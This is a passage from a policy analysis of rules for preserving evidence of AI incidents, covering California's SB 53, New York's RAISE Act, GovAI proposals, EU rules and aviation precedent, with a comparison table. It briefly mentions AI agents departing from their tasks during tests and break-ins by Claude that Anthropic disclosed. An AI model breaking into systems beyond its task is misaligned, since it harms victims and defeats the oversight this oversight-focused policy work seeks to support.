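California's SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could supply all four from an employee's memory. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring developers to preserve evidence. Large developers would have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law nearer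 to California's. Even the earlier text covered test procedures and results, which need not include the transcript of an agent that departed from its task during a test.

SB 53 requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that promised in its framework to keep test transcripts for a year would be legally bound to do so, which would partly close the gap. But nothing requires developers to make that promise, and their lawyers may advise against it because it would be binding.

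The fifth of GovAI's seven recommendations would close the gap by law, by having regulators specify what data frontier developers must preserve. The others would make such a rule more useful. Developers would have to report near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would bring most of the 2026 cases within the rules. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. More reliable attribution of agents would help a victim find out whose agent had broken in. After an incident, the developer would have to plan fixes, regulators would check that it had made them, and other companies would learn from it.

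The remaining proposal is to try out safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection if they reported early and candidly. Without that protection, a company that must keep every transcript for a year and expects to be sued over what they contain has a reason not to look at them.

Specifying which data to keep is hard because a list that is too short can do harm. If a regulator required only prompts and outputs, a company might stop keeping the system prompts, permissions and tool results that explain them. Most urgently, a developer that learns of an incident or near-miss should have to suspend deletion of every record that might relate to it, whatever the format, until an investigator releases them. This is also the simplest requirement, and American airlines already work under a similar one.

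### Should the law go into detail?

The U.S. agencies NIST, NSA and CISA chose not to prescribe much in their documents. They expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out their practices. Detailed rules could become outdated, for the same reasons engineers give against fixing a log format too early.

They could also make some companies worse at keeping evidence. A company that dislikes old records can delete them as soon as the six-month legal minimum ends and say that it followed the law. Deletion at six months would almost certainly have destroyed the transcripts of Claude's January break-in. A rule requiring companies to keep everyone's conversations would also resemble the telecoms directive that the EU's highest court struck down in 2014.

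Another complaint is that reporting rules penalise diligent companies. Anthropic had four break-ins to disclose because it had kept and searched its old transcripts. A competitor that had the same break-ins but kept transcripts for only 30 days might have had nothing to disclose and ended up with a better reputation.

This last complaint is a good argument for a minimum period, since a company gains no advantage by deleting logs sooner than its competitors if the law sets the same minimum for all of them. The privacy objection is serious, but it applies mainly to the public's conversations. A rule limited to a developer's own tests and internal agents would cover the incidents that took longest to surface and would expose far fewer people. To address the concern that rules become outdated, AI regulators could start with a short list of required data and revise it after each major investigation.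 The FAA's first requirement for flight data recorders, in the late 1950s, covered only five measurements, and the agency lengthened the list over the following decades as recorders improved and accidents revealed what was missing.

The hardest problem to avoid is companies treating a minimum retention period as a deletion date. The European wording requires a retention period that suits the purpose and is at least six months. This is a reasonable attempt, but it will work only if regulators are willing to tell a company that six months was too short.

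The table compares the rules by design choice. A dash means the rule requires nothing on that point.

| Rule | How long | What triggers preservation | Who holds the record | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules | At least 60 days after an accident, or until the NTSB releases the record | An accident or listed incident | The airline, until the NTSB takes custody | Listed measurements |
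| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | At least six months | — | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Instructions for interpreting logs; fixed contents only for remote biometric identification |
| EU code of practice (signatories only) | Five years for incident documentation; — for ordinary transcripts | A serious incident | The developer | A list of facts to document |
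| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | — | — (an incident triggers only a report) | — (Illinois requires an annual outside audit) | — |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices (voluntary) | Retaining evidence is a recommended practice | A control incident | The developer, with outside auditors encouraged | Nothing binding |
| Justice Department memo (guidance to prosecutors) | — | — (prosecutors ask whether the company could preserve evidence) | — | Any form that permits a reliable account |
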